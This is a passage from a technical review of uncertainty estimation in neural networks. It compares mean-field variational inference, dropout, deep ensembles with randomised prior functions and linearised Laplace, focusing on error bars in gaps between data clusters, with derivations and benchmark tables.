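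They returned to the two clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and computed the ratio at 300 evenly spaced points on the line from (−1.2, −1.2) to (1.2, 1.2), which crosses both clusters and the gap. The networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 50 units. At each depth, they adjusted the prior so that the standard deviation of the output at the cluster centres was between 10 and 15 before any data were included.

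Mean-field inference and dropout were often about ten times overconfident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not reduce these errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, and the two-layer case took a million samples. The researchers could not ensure that it converged in larger networks, so the comparisons for deeper networks rely on the Gaussian process alone.

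With a much narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks. The error bars in the gap were still either too narrow or no wider than those at the data when the networks had three hidden layers and the clusters were placed randomly in five dimensions. In the active-learning study on Naval, depth made the problems less severe but did not remove them.

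### Starting from a good solution

The optimiser may never have reached the good solutions that Theorem 3 guarantees exist. Foong and colleagues tested this by starting the optimiser from one. They drew data from the Gaussian process, so the model suited the data, and fixed the noise at its true level. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process's exact predictions, which gave the networks in-between uncertainty.

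After 50,000 steps, the researchers began to mix in the usual objective, raising its share by a tenth every 10,000 steps. Once it had fully replaced the matching loss, they trained for another 100,000 steps. Both the mean-field and the dropout networks lost their in-between uncertainty.

Training can move away from a good answer even when it starts near one, so a bad starting point can't be the whole explanation. Foong and colleagues conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible for the narrow error bars in the gap. The test doesn't prove that a network with narrow error bars there achieves the best value of the objective, because training might have ended in another local optimum.

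The form of the evidence lower bound may explain this. Its likelihood term depends only on predictions at the observations, so wide error bars in the gap do not increase it. Its KL term penalises every weight that is nearly fixed. Holding the standard deviation of a mean-zero weight at a hundredth of its prior value adds about 4.1 to the penalty, so a hundred such weights add about 410. The construction behind Theorem 3 needs almost all its weights to be nearly fixed, so a distribution whose weights vary more can achieve a higher bound even if its error bars are too narrow in the gap.

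### The case for deep mean-field networks

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend the mean-field approximation for deep networks. They argue that a deep network can produce a rich set of predictions from a simple distribution over its weights, whereas a shallow network would need a complicated one. Adding layers also takes much less computation than modelling the correlation between every pair of weights.

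They begin with networks that have no activation functions, where multiplying the weight matrices gives a single matrix. The entries of that matrix can be correlated even if the original weights are independent, because the same weight contributes to several entries. They prove that three layers of weights are enough to allow a non-zero correlation between any two entries. Such a network can also reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a distribution with structured correlations that other researchers use as a richer alternative to mean-field inference. A more limited version of the argument holds near a given input for piecewise-linear networks.

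They also strengthened Theorem 3 by proving that a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can approximate the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance. But they warned that this may require enormous width and very small weight variances, both of which could give a poor evidence lower bound. Their proof therefore does not show that variational inference will find such a distribution.

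To study real posteriors, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They fitted two Gaussians to the main peak of the samples, one with full covariance and one with independent weights. Assuming independence made the fit much less accurate with one hidden layer, but only slightly less accurate in deeper networks. However, they started the sampler at a mean-field solution, which may have favoured peaks that suit the approximation. The ReLU networks' test accuracy also fell from 99 per cent with one hidden layer to 75 per cent with ten, so the samples from the deepest networks are less reliable.

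Farquhar and colleagues also made comparisons on standard benchmarks. On Iris, a small flower-classification dataset, full covariance improved predictions in networks with one hidden layer but not in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, they compared published results for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training. In one network, the diagonal and correlated versions both reached 78.6 per cent accuracy, but the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) was 0.046 for the diagonal version and 0.020 for the correlated one. In a larger network, the errors were 0.057 and 0.028. The researchers call such differences marginal, although the diagonal version's error was about twice as large both times. In a third comparison, between two variational methods, the mean-field one had the lower error, at 0.029 against 0.080.

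They also tested a gap directly by training mean-field networks with 100 units per layer on 750 noisy points of a sine wave from each of two intervals, −2 to −1.4 and 1.0 to 1.8. With one hidden layer, the error bars did not widen between the intervals. With three, they widened clearly, though less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The three-layer result comes from a single training run, which they present only as proof that such networks exist.

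### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept each other's theorems. Their conclusions differ because they ask different things of an approximation and test it under different conditions.

| | Foong and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a good approximation | Agreement with exact predictions under the same prior | Benchmark performance, and the cost of ignoring correlations between weights |
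| Prior in the gap experiments | Scaled to keep the spread of outputs moderate | Standard normal for every weight |
| Tempering in the gap experiments | None | Temperature of 65 for the three-layer network |
| Tasks | Regression with up to 14 input dimensions | From small datasets to ImageNet |

*Tempering* changes the balance between the data and the prior. Under the usual convention for variational inference, a temperature of 65 divides the log-likelihood by 65, so the 1,500 points count for about as much as 23. Farquhar and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find a suitable one. The prior also matters. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units, standard normal weights and biases give the output a standard deviation of more than 350 at the origin, while the sine wave ranges only from −1 to 1.

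Foong and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases, noting that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might together give useful error bars that have little to do with exact inference. The three-layer figure is still evidence that mean-field training can produce in-between uncertainty in a deep network. But it doesn't show that training will do so without tempering and with a moderate prior, the conditions under which Foong and colleagues found the failure.

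Changing the temperature cannot easily correct error bars of the wrong shape. Odgers and colleagues showed that in linear regression, changing the temperature of the whole posterior multiplies every mean-field variance by the same factor, and no single factor suits inputs both near the data and far from them. This result does not directly apply to the three-layer network, because that network is nonlinear and its temperature may affect only the data term.

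Farquhar and colleagues object that the evidence against deep mean-field networks comes from very small problems, with at most 55 training points in the largest experiment they discuss. They also note that the one-layer theorem concerns the variance of a network's outputs, not how often a classifier changes its decision. In several dimensions, the theorem bounds the variance inside a box around the origin only by the sum of the variances at its corners. This bound is very loose for a ten-dimensional box, which has 1,024 corners. These are fair objections to applying the theorem to image classifiers, but they don't explain the failures measured in deep regression networks.

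Farquhar (2022) returned to the dispute in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* and stated that he had not shown that variational inference finds the nearly optimal distributions. He also examined existing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from a 20-layer image classifier. The weights were almost uncorrelated in many layers but more correlated in the middle and later ones. Some of that correlation could be estimation error, because each run had only 150 to 240 samples.

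### Very wide networks ignore the data

Theorem 3 may require a very wide network, but at large widths the best mean-field approximation can fit the data poorly. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved a result for networks of any depth with *odd* activation functions, which satisfy $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, such as tanh. For a fixed dataset with Gaussian noise, the best mean-field approximation gives the same predictions as the prior in the limit of infinite width, while the exact posterior approaches the Gaussian process fitted to the data.

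The argument for the mean prediction is short when there is one hidden layer. Suppose the network has $M$ hidden units, one input, standard normal priors and no output bias:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,\phi(u_ix+v_i)$$

Because the weights are independent, the mean prediction is a sum of products $\mathbb E[w_i]\,\mathbb E[\phi(u_ix+v_i)]$. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ have mean zero, the second factor is zero by symmetry. To move the mean prediction away from zero, training must therefore give non-zero means to weights in both layers, and the KL term penalises the square of every mean. For activation functions with a slope of at most 1, this leads to

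$$\big|\mathbb E[f(x)]\big|\le\frac{2(1+|x|)}{\sqrt M}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The KL term of the best approximation stays bounded as the network gets wider. The prior is always a possible choice of $q$, with a KL of zero, and the fit to a fixed dataset can improve on the prior's fit only by a limited amount. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as $M$ grows, whatever the data are. The variance also returns to its prior value, though the proof is longer.

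This result concerns the optimum of the evidence lower bound, so a better optimiser would not help. It is compatible with Theorem 3 because a wide, deep mean-field family can contain an excellent approximation even when the bound is higher for one that ignores the data. The resulting error bars are wide in the gap, but they do not reflect the data even at the clusters.

The effect appears in networks of ordinary size. With two observations, whose outputs were −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that the mean prediction of a one-layer network was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000. Their theoretical bounds are much looser and give no useful guarantee at common widths, particularly for deep networks. They also showed that the theorem doesn't extend to ReLU by constructing a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does not ignore. But wider ReLU networks still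 fitted worse on every dataset they used to compare widths.

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same contrast between activation functions. They trained networks on 500 noisy points from an oscillating curve. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units in one hidden layer, the mean-field predictions reverted to the prior. ReLU networks with 20 units per layer generally improved in accuracy and coverage as the number of hidden layers increased from one to six.

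That improvement was on test points from the same range as the training data. When Sheinkman and Wade tested one-layer ReLU networks with 200 units beyond that range, uncertainty did not increase as expected with either mean-field inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This tested extrapolation rather than a gap, but it shows that good coverage near the data is weak evidence of reliable error bars elsewhere. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a safe reference only if it has explored the posterior properly, which Sheinkman and Wade doubted for their wider networks.

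### Variational training of large networks

*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) describes how earlier variational methods failed to keep up as networks grew.

Since then, large-scale training has become practical. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* uses IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for each weight, to train models that answer questions about images. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reports that IVON trained the language model GPT-2 and a 50-layer image classifier in almost the same time as AdamW, a standard optimiser, with slightly better accuracy.

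These results show that independent Gaussian weights are computationally practical in large networks. They don't settle the dispute about error bars in the gaps between clusters, because running time and accuracy on ordinary test data don't depend on those error bars. Users can also partly control how random the weights are. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which applies IVON to reinforcement learning, does this through a setting called the effective sample size. A smaller value gives noisier weights and more varied predictions, much as a higher temperature does.

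Success at scale also does not guarantee reliable training on the small problems where exact references exist. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested IVON on a network with 83 weights and 200 data points. Even with settings chosen by an exhaustive search, IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs.

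## Why ensembles can agree where they have no data

Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout restrict how a network's weights can vary together. A *deep ensemble* has no such restriction. It is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. People treat the networks' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In a gap, there are no data to make the networks agree, but training doesn't push them apart either, so their disagreement there depends on what differences remain from their random starting weights.

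### From several networks to one number

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. For regression, each of the $M$ networks usually predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The ensemble predicts the average mean $\mu(x)$. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, split its total variance as follows:

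$$\sigma^2(x)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the law of total variance again, with the networks as the candidate functions. If five networks predict 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the epistemic term is 0.4.

For classification, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities $p_m$. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of network:

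$$I(x)=H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. If one network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5. The entropy of that average is 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), while each network's entropy is 0.325 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both networks predicted 0.5, the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero.

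Small ensembles measure disagreement imprecisely. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* puts the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from five networks at about 35 per cent, assuming independent Gaussian predictions.

### What remains of the random start

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an exact formula for the disagreement between members of an ensemble of linear models, $f(x)=w^\top x$, with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Each member's starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, and the member is then trained by gradient descent on the squared error until it fits the data exactly.

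The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training changes the weights only in directions that those inputs span. The rest of the starting weights stay as they were, and the members can differ only in that part. The variance of their predictions at a new input $x_*$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)]=\alpha^2\,\lVert P_Nx_*\rVert^2,\qquad P_N=I-X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X$$

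The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $P_N$ removes from $x_*$ everything that they span.

Let $x_*$ be the midpoint of two training inputs, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. Since $P_Nx_1$ and $P_Nx_2$ are both zero, so is $P_Nx_*$. All members therefore give the same prediction at the midpoint, however far apart $x_1$ and $x_2$ are and however large $\alpha$ is. The same is true at every weighted sum of training inputs. A linear forecaster that takes the last 24 values of a series has only 24 weights, so 24 linearly independent training windows are enough to make all members agree on every possible window.

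Exact Bayesian inference in the same model would also give no uncertainty at the midpoint. If the prior gives every weight a standard deviation of $\tau$, the posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx_*\rVert^2$, which is zero there. Zero variance is correct if the true function is linear, because its values at $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine its value halfway between them. The ensemble's agreement is a fault only if the true function can be nonlinear between the two points.

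### When a gap input escapes

Networks can also represent nonlinear functions. If the hidden layers are fixed and only the output weights are trained, the formula still holds with the vector of hidden activations $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Members then agree at the midpoint if $\phi$ changes linearly between the two training inputs, as it does when no ReLU unit switches on or off between them. They can disagree if some units respond nonlinearly in the gap and the training activations don't span the activations there.

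The earlier network with two hidden units, $f(x)=b+w_1\psi(x)+w_2\psi(-x)$, bends at 0. Its activations, including a constant 1 for the bias, are $(1,0,1)$ at −1, $(1,1,0)$ at +1 and $(1,0,0)$ at 0. The only direction orthogonal to both training vectors is $(1,-1,-1)$, which corresponds to the tent function that peaks at 0 and is zero at the observations. The projection of $(1,0,0)$ onto this direction has squared length 1/3, so the standard deviation at 0 is $0.58\alpha$.

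With $\alpha=1$, this matches the exact posterior, whereas the mean-field approximation gave 0.07. The members start with independent weights, but fitting the data introduces the correlations between weights that mean-field inference leaves out.

The match depends on choosing $\alpha=1$. The ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact posterior variance, and people usually choose $\alpha$ to make training work well rather than to express a belief about the function. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, for starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The formula's median error was 1.9 per cent, and the ensemble had the correct variance only where $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$.

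A penalty on squared weights, which is common in practice, removes even this disagreement in a linear ensemble if training runs long enough. The penalty shrinks the part of each member's starting weights that the data don't affect, so all members converge to the same solution.

When the hidden layers also train, the bends can move, so no such simple formula applies. But the data support a bend in the gap only if it improves the fit at the clusters, as Thakur and colleagues argued for networks with a Bayesian last layer.

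### When training removes the disagreement

Young also studied a case in which many different datasets train the same network. The problem is artificial and has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden fair coin $J$ sets the probability of a positive outcome at input 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Outcomes at input 0 are fair coin flips independent of $J$. All the observed data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the outcome at input 1, which represents the gap.

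Someone who knew $J$ would predict 0.9 or 0.1, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. Without knowing $J$, the best prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the true epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble would give this value if half its members predicted 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Each network took 12 observations from input 0 and predicted the outcome at input 1, and every training step used fresh tasks with new values of $J$. The ensembles' mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early value reflected only the random starting weights. Later, all the networks' predictions approached 0.5, because that prediction alone minimises the average loss. Young proved that the mutual information collapses in this way whenever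 training brings every member to the same best predictor.

A prediction of 0.5 is correct for someone who doesn't know $J$ and would pass any calibration test, so the trained networks were not overconfident in the ordinary sense. But they mistakenly counted nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, which would mislead a person deciding where to collect data. In the usual ensemble, every member trains on one fixed dataset and never sees an outcome from the gap. The networks in this experiment are instead closer to forecasting models that learn from many series and then take a new one as input.

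### Why more data from the clusters may not help

The two-input problem also shows that epistemic uncertainty can persist however much data people collect. Observations at input 0 have the same distribution for both values of $J$, so they reveal nothing about $J$. Even one observation at input 1 is informative, and Young proved that after $k$ of them the remaining epistemic uncertainty is at most $0.6^k$ nats, or about 0.006 after ten.

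Real data may occasionally fall in a gap, but this helps only when the dataset is large enough to include several such points. If one observation in a thousand came from input 1, Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty would remain with up to about 780 observations.

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young argues that this definition contradicts the usual measure, mutual information, under which all 0.368 nats are epistemic. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

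More data from the clusters can even increase the mutual information. In Young's example with Gaussian processes, all the data lay between −3 and 3, and a hidden variable changed the size of the function's variation only outside that range. At an input of 4, the mutual information between the hidden variable and the outcome rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. The extra observations carried no information about the hidden variable, but they made its two possible values easier to distinguish using an outcome at 4.

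These results hold only if the data carry no information about what is unknown in the gap. The earlier Gaussian-process example doesn't meet this condition, because the observations at −1 and +1 reduced the uncertainty at 0.

### Disagreement in trained networks

In small examples with one input, ensembles can either agree or disagree where they have no data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) trained a ten-member ensemble on a synthetic regression task with clustered inputs, and the ensemble's uncertainty collapsed between the clusters. But in a classification example in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), five networks disagreed across the middle of the input range, from −2 to 2, which gave high mutual information there.

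Averaging can also hide disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, fitted a sine curve from four noisy points, using ten groups of networks and treating each group's average as one prediction. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, their averages disagreed less in the regions between the training points. This is expected, because averaging 64 independent predictions cuts the standard deviation to an eighth.

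Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally. In ensembles trained on images of handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy barely changed. Kirsch then extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of that width. This result fits the explanation but, as Kirsch notes, does not prove it. The wider ensembles were also slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, so disagreement can fall without becoming less useful for ranking inputs.

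#### Graph networks and traffic speeds

Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of *graph neural networks*, in which each node of a graph repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours. One of their eight datasets, PEMS, contains traffic speeds on a road network. The models had to predict speeds at places without a measurement, so the gaps were in space rather than time.

| Method on PEMS | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error (root mean square) |
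|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant prediction, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that, on average, it gave the true speeds a likelihood almost three times lower than the constant prediction did. Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked where there were measurements, whereas the Gaussian process became less certain away from them. The Bayesian network, trained with variational inference, also did much better than the ensemble, though it had half as many hidden units per layer and a specially scaled prior.

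On the other datasets, the ensembles did better than a constant prediction but only slightly better than a single network. They raised the likelihood of the test data by less than 1 per cent in the main classification tasks and typically by about 5 per cent in regression, compared with roughly 20 per cent in well-known studies of image models. To find where the regression gain came from, the researchers kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The score hardly changed on two of the three main regression datasets, so the gain there came from better predictions rather than from disagreement between members.

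The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. When the researchers averaged the weights into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member.

A bound on the disagreement helps explain this. The *Dirichlet energy* of a set of predictions is the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of their squared difference. Suppose that every member fits the measured nodes exactly and that the members' average energy is at most $\rho$. Then

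$$\sum_v\operatorname{Var}[f(v)]\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that any exact fit can have. The number $\lambda$ is small when some unmeasured nodes are poorly connected to the measured ones.

The difference between one member's predictions and the ensemble mean is zero at every measured node. Averaged over the members, the energy of this difference equals the members' average energy minus the energy of the mean, so it is at most $\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}$. A difference that starts at zero and changes little from node to node can become large only across a long gap. On a simple chain with a measurement at each end, lengthening the gap from 9 unmeasured nodes to 99 makes $1/\lambda$ about a hundred times larger.

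The bound therefore allows more disagreement in longer gaps, but only if the members' energy is high enough. Graph networks tend to make neighbouring predictions similar, which keeps the energy low. In a demonstration on a chain of 100 nodes, ordinary networks that didn't use the graph disagreed substantially between the measured nodes, while deep graph networks barely disagreed. However, the bound doesn't describe training and can't by itself explain why the Bayesian network did better on PEMS.

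#### Evidence in favour of ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They compared ensembles with the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to randomly reweighted versions of its training data. They trained several networks from different random starts on each version, which let them split the mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the randomness of training.

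In all four of Jain and Bates's classification tasks, randomness in training contributed more to the epistemic uncertainty than the data did. The data's contribution was 11 per cent as large as that of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and 66 per cent as large on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble gave between 84 and 98 per cent of the training part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows, and they conclude that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

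That proof assumes that the data eventually identify a single set of parameters, which they don't when several functions fit the clusters equally well. Reweighting the examples adds no information about the gaps between clusters. In Young's linear model, reweighting doesn't even change a member's final weights, because a member that fits every example exactly also fits any reweighted version. All the disagreement then comes from the random start, whatever the value of $\alpha$. So even when training randomness dominates, its size may be wrong.

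In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles of image classifiers on familiar and shifted test images. Ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted images, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The extra disagreement mostly reflected uncertainty already present in single networks' predictions.

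Newer engineering results show that an ensemble's disagreement can reveal some kinds of unfamiliar input much better than others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested a five-member ensemble trained to predict airflow over cars with sloping rears. Disagreement among the members barely distinguished notchbacks from familiar cars, scoring 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.88 for estate cars, but disagreement about the pressure on them rose by only 11 per cent while the error rose by 35 per cent. These tests, like those of Abe and colleagues, concern shifts to new kinds of input, not gaps between clusters.

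### Adding a fixed random function

Young's formula points to a repair. If disagreement comes from the random start, each member can carry a random function that training cannot change. Ian Osband and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name *randomised prior functions*. Member $m$ predicts

$$f_m(x)=h_m(x)+g_m(x)$$

where $g_m$ is fixed and only $h_m$ trains. To fit the labels, $h_m$ must cancel $g_m$ at the training inputs. In the gap, nothing makes it do so, and the members differ by whatever part of $g_m$ remains.

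In the linear case, suppose the weights of $g_m$ have standard deviation $\tau$ and those of $h_m$ start at zero. The variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx_*\rVert^2$, the same as in the Bayesian posterior for noise-free labels. If the weights of $h_m$ instead start with standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance is $(\alpha^2+\tau^2)\lVert P_Nx_*\rVert^2$, which is too large. A penalty on the weights of $h_m$ doesn't shrink $g_m$, so the ensemble members still disagree after long training.

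The random functions must therefore have the scale of the prior. If they are ten times too small, the error bars in the gap are ten times too narrow. They must also bend there. Consider again the observations at −1 and +1, and suppose that $h_m$ simply joins its values at these points with a straight line. Member $m$ then differs from the others at 0 by $g_m(0)-\tfrac12[g_m(-1)+g_m(1)]$. If $g_m$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process in the earlier example, the variance of this difference is

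$$1+\frac{1+a^4}{2}-2a$$

where $a=\exp(-1/(2\ell^2))$, as before.

| Length scale $\ell$ of the random functions | Standard deviation at 0, exact | Standard deviation at 0, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The ensemble comes close to the exact answer, but without the random functions its members would all agree at 0. If each $g_m$ were a straight line, the difference would be zero and the repair would have no effect at any scale.

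Diaz-Bone and colleagues saw this happen. They tried two kinds of random function on their synthetic task. Small random ReLU networks, the usual choice, were nearly straight across the whole input range, and the uncertainty still collapsed between the clusters. Sums of cosines with random frequencies kept it, and it grew with distance from the data:

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\cos(\omega_ix+b_i)$$

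Each frequency $\omega_i$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$, and each shift $b_i$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. With many terms, $g$ behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and a variance of 1. This choice suited the task, since the true function also came from a Gaussian process. On other problems, the user must choose $\ell$ by tuning or from knowledge of the subject.

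## Tests on held-out middle regions, and the methods that pass them

Randomly chosen test points almost never fall in a gap, so in their 2019 paper Foong and colleagues built *gap splits* of nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used for benchmarks. They sorted each dataset by one input, set aside the middle third of the points for testing and trained on the outer two-thirds. They made one such split for each input.

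A good method must also do well on ordinary random splits. Otherwise a model with wide error bars everywhere would pass. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Values can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Wine, random | Wine, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
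| Ordinary network | 1.12 | 104.53 | −5.48 | 260.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.82 | 100.16 | −5.79 | 385.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Full-covariance inference | 1.76 | 9.22 | −3.37 | −2.18 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.49 | −6.40 | 15.66 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2.77 | 14.08 | −3.19 | −2.20 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

On energy and naval, the ordinary and mean-field networks did dozens to hundreds of nats worse than linearised Laplace, a method explained below. An error of $z$ predicted standard deviations adds $z^2/2$ nats to the score. The mean-field score of 385 on naval would correspond to typical errors of about 28 standard deviations if the error bars were as narrow in the gap as on the random splits. With ReLU units the mean-field score was worse, at 1,962, and a second hidden layer only reduced it to 1,119.

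Full-covariance inference and sampled Laplace scored better than linearised Laplace on the naval gap splits, but they had fitted naval much less closely on the random splits, which suggests that their error bars were wide everywhere. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits and avoided the worst failures on the gap splits. Its naval score was still 22 nats worse on the gap splits than on the random splits, so its error bars in the gap were too narrow for its errors.

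### Why only some datasets reveal the fault

On wine, no method's score changed by more than about 0.02 nats. On power and protein, none of these methods lost more than 0.2 nats. Even the ordinary network, which has no epistemic uncertainty, did about as well as the others. Its predictions must have been nearly as accurate in the gap as elsewhere, so it didn't need wider error bars there.

The loss from a wrong prediction also depends on the noise level. Suppose a network's prediction in the gap is off by 0.5, for outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. If the network has learned a noise level of 0.8, this error adds about 0.2 nats to the loss. If it has learned a noise level of 0.02, the same error adds about 312 nats. Naval has very little noise, since a Gaussian process with only 55 labelled points predicted its outcomes with a typical error of 0.04.

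The arrangement of the inputs may matter too. Foong and colleagues later found that most of the variation in the naval dataset's inputs lies along a single direction, so removing the middle of one input's range tends to remove the middle of many others. When the inputs are unrelated, the remaining training points still resemble the test points in every other input.

The evidence for linearised Laplace therefore comes mainly from two datasets, energy and naval. When Foong and colleagues left them out, linearised Laplace performed about as well as mean-field inference. The averages on energy are also imprecise. The mean-field average of 100 has a standard error of 59, so a few of the eight splits probably account for most of the loss.

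### How linearised Laplace works

The method starts from an ordinary trained network. Training with a penalty on squared weights gives the most probable weights, $\hat\theta$. The next step is to compute, for each training input $x_n$, the gradient $g(x_n)$, which lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. These gradients give the curvature matrix

$$A=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^{\top}+\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

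where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_i^2$ is the prior variance of weight $i$. The matrix measures how quickly the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction. Finally, the method treats the network as linear in its weights:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+g(x)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The posterior over the weights of this linear model is Gaussian with covariance $A^{-1}$, so the predictive variance is

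$$\operatorname{Var}[y_*]=\sigma^2+g(x_*)^{\top}A^{-1}g(x_*)$$

(The 2019 paper prints a stray minus sign in front of the inverse, which would make the second term negative.)

The earlier network with two hidden units, $f(x)=b+w_1\psi(x)+w_2\psi(-x)$, shows why this formula can give wide error bars in a gap. It is already linear in its three random weights. With observations at −1 and +1, noise of 0.1 and standard normal priors,

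$$A=\begin{pmatrix}201&100&100\\100&101&0\\100&0&101\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient at 0 is $(1,0,0)$, so the variance of $f(0)$ is the top-left entry of $A^{-1}$, which is 0.336. The standard deviation is therefore 0.58, the same as the exact posterior's. If we delete the off-diagonal entries of $A$ before inverting, the variance becomes 1/201 and the standard deviation falls to 0.07, the mean-field answer. Inverting the whole matrix accounts for the entries of 100, which represent how a change in $b$ can offset a change in $w_1$ or $w_2$ at the observations.

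A shortcut that takes less computation replaces $A^{-1}$ with a constant, so the uncertainty depends only on the length of the gradient. In this example, the squared length is 2 at the observations and 1 at 0, so the shortcut makes the model most confident in the gap. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that the gradient's length tracked a sampling-based reference well on six classification problems, but did much worse than the Laplace approximation on a nonlinear regression problem.

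Sampled Laplace uses the same Gaussian over the weights but runs the original network with weights drawn from it. These weights can be far from $\hat\theta$, where the network no longer behaves like its linear approximation and may not fit the data. On the synthetic sine data, Foong and colleagues found the sampled fit so poor that the error bars filled the whole plot. Linearising the network adds another approximation, but it makes the predictions consistent with the Gaussian.

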